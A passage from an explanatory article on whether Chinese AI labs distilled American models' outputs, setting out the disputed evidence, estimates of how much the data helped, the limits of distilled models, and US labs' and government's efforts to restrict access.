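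China rejected all of this. Its embassy called the White House's April version of the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and Beijing criticized the advisory within a day, as Associated Press (2026) reported. DeepSeek's researchers had already disputed an earlier accusation that they built R1 with reasoning extracted from OpenAI's models. R1-Zero partly supports them, because reinforcement learning alone raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the text DeepSeek used for pre-training, or the examples it later used to refine R1, could still have included American models' outputs.

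Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic described its evidence and gave an approximate example prompt, but it didn't publish the logs, and only the accused companies know what they did with the answers. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's outputs. Another method is to compare the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI notes that one such analysis could suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, but it isn't sure how much weight to give the analysis. Anthropic also reports that a former ByteDance researcher said Chinese labs use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines. This testimony is useful, but Anthropic chose it for a paper arguing for tighter controls.

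### How much the data could have helped

Lambert thinks the exchanges could have meaningfully improved post-training at Moonshot and MiniMax. He estimates that they total 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, and he thinks a tenfold increase over that is very reasonable. His estimate may be too high, because the September advisory mentions only "billions of tokens" for six companies and several American models, though officials may have used the phrase loosely.

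He dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. The volume alone doesn't show that, since DeepSeek transformed the Qwen models with a similar number of tokens, though spread over five times as many examples. But those models hadn't learned to reason at length before, and a small amount of data helps a lab most when it is entering a new field. By 2026 DeepSeek already had excellent reasoning models of its own.

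Data like this is also cheap. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, MiniMax's exchanges would have cost between $1.3 million and $3.3 million, or 1% to 2% of what the company spent on research compute in a year. Lambert argues that a lab with money but few chips can buy compute this way, and that evading a ban on accounts is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

Lambert doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training, and he doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag. Collecting a teacher model's answers is easy, but researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, and it's hard to predict which teacher will work best. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the teams behind open reasoning datasets have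 struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and often do best with a smaller one.

This is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. Lambert builds open models and relies on synthetic data, so he has a stake in the argument but also direct experience of the technique. The agencies may know things about the companies' plans that he doesn't. High volumes show that the companies badly wanted the data, but they are only indirect evidence of how much it improved their models.

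### What a follower still has to do itself

Small distilled models lose breadth first. The distilled 1.5B Qwen model scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH-500, but on GPQA, where guessing gets 25%, its margin over chance was only about a fifth of R1's. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its breadth of capabilities.

Even a large student model can end up with a narrow range of skills. Ettinger and colleagues compared the distilled 32B model with Alibaba's own version, which started from the same base. The distilled model scored 70.3 on AIME, a maths test, against 15.7 for Alibaba's. But it scored lower on following instructions (23.8 against 36.7) and on a comparison of chat answers (26.2 against 81.9). DeepSeek was trying to demonstrate reasoning and didn't tune the model for chat, so a company building a product would do better. Still,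 anyone who saw only the maths scores would have badly overestimated the model. People can make the same mistake when a lab collects answers mainly for the skills that popular benchmarks measure.

The follower also needs its own reinforcement learning. Another model's answers can't replace the follower's own attempts, and generating those takes most of the compute. Lambert therefore sees distillation as a starting point. In a new domain, such as a physics benchmark where American labs are far ahead, a follower can use a frontier model's answers for a first round of fine-tuning, but it must then spend a long time generating and filtering more data and running reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation matters less than it used to because labs now get more of their performance from that later stage.

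Anthropic argues that chip controls also hinder distillation, since a lab needs a certain amount of compute to do it effectively. The fine-tuning itself takes little compute. For a model with Kimi K2's 33 billion active parameters, even 400 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, under 3% of K2's pre-training compute. If Anthropic is right, the compute must be needed for the reinforcement learning that follows.

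Finally, a follower can't train on a stronger model's outputs until it has access to that model. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, came out too late for its outputs to be used in training Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Distillation can help a follower catch up sooner after a release, but the follower still has to collect the outputs and finish its own training.

### Attempts to restrict access

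Labs have responded mainly by hiding information and checking customers more closely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show users only summaries of their models' reasoning. Anthropic built software to detect suspicious patterns across accounts and began sharing technical evidence with other labs and cloud providers. It also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which resellers had exploited most. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that many existing technical defences may fail.

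More drastically, a lab could withhold its best models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for about two months. A lab could also offer its models only inside its own products. Lambert doubts that any leading lab will do this soon, because too much of their business depends on selling access to developers.

The US government has so far relied on warnings and coordination. A White House memo of 23 April promised to share information about distillation campaigns and help companies act together against them, which Lawfare's writers found underwhelming. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memo as an effort to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation attacks, and Anthropic wants Congress to state explicitly that they are illegal. After the September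 advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose conduct amounts to stealing intellectual property, according to KEYT.

Any law would have to separate this from ordinary practice. LawAI points out that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the memo, called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. American labs' terms have long banned using their models' outputs to build competitors, but Lambert knows of no action against smaller developers who did it. As open models improve, followers can also train on their outputs without breaking anyone's terms.

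It is not yet clear that the restrictions have lengthened the lag. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 came out after Anthropic's announcement in February and still matched their American targets within six months, by Cloutier and colleagues' measure. But both came out within about four months of the announcement, so their developers could have collected data before the checks got stricter. No Chinese lab appeared to have matched Mythos Preview by early December 2026, which may be a sign that the lag has grown. But Mythos Preview was also an unusually large advance, so limited access is only one possible reason.

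If American labs managed to cut off distillation completely, the Institute for Progress's estimate implies that the lag would grow by about six months. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* instead predicts a temporary setback, because Chinese data companies would start selling what Chinese labs now take from American models. According to the article, independent labs would suffer most. Companies like ByteDance and Xiaomi have their own video or device data, which the article rates as at least as good as Google's or Apple's.
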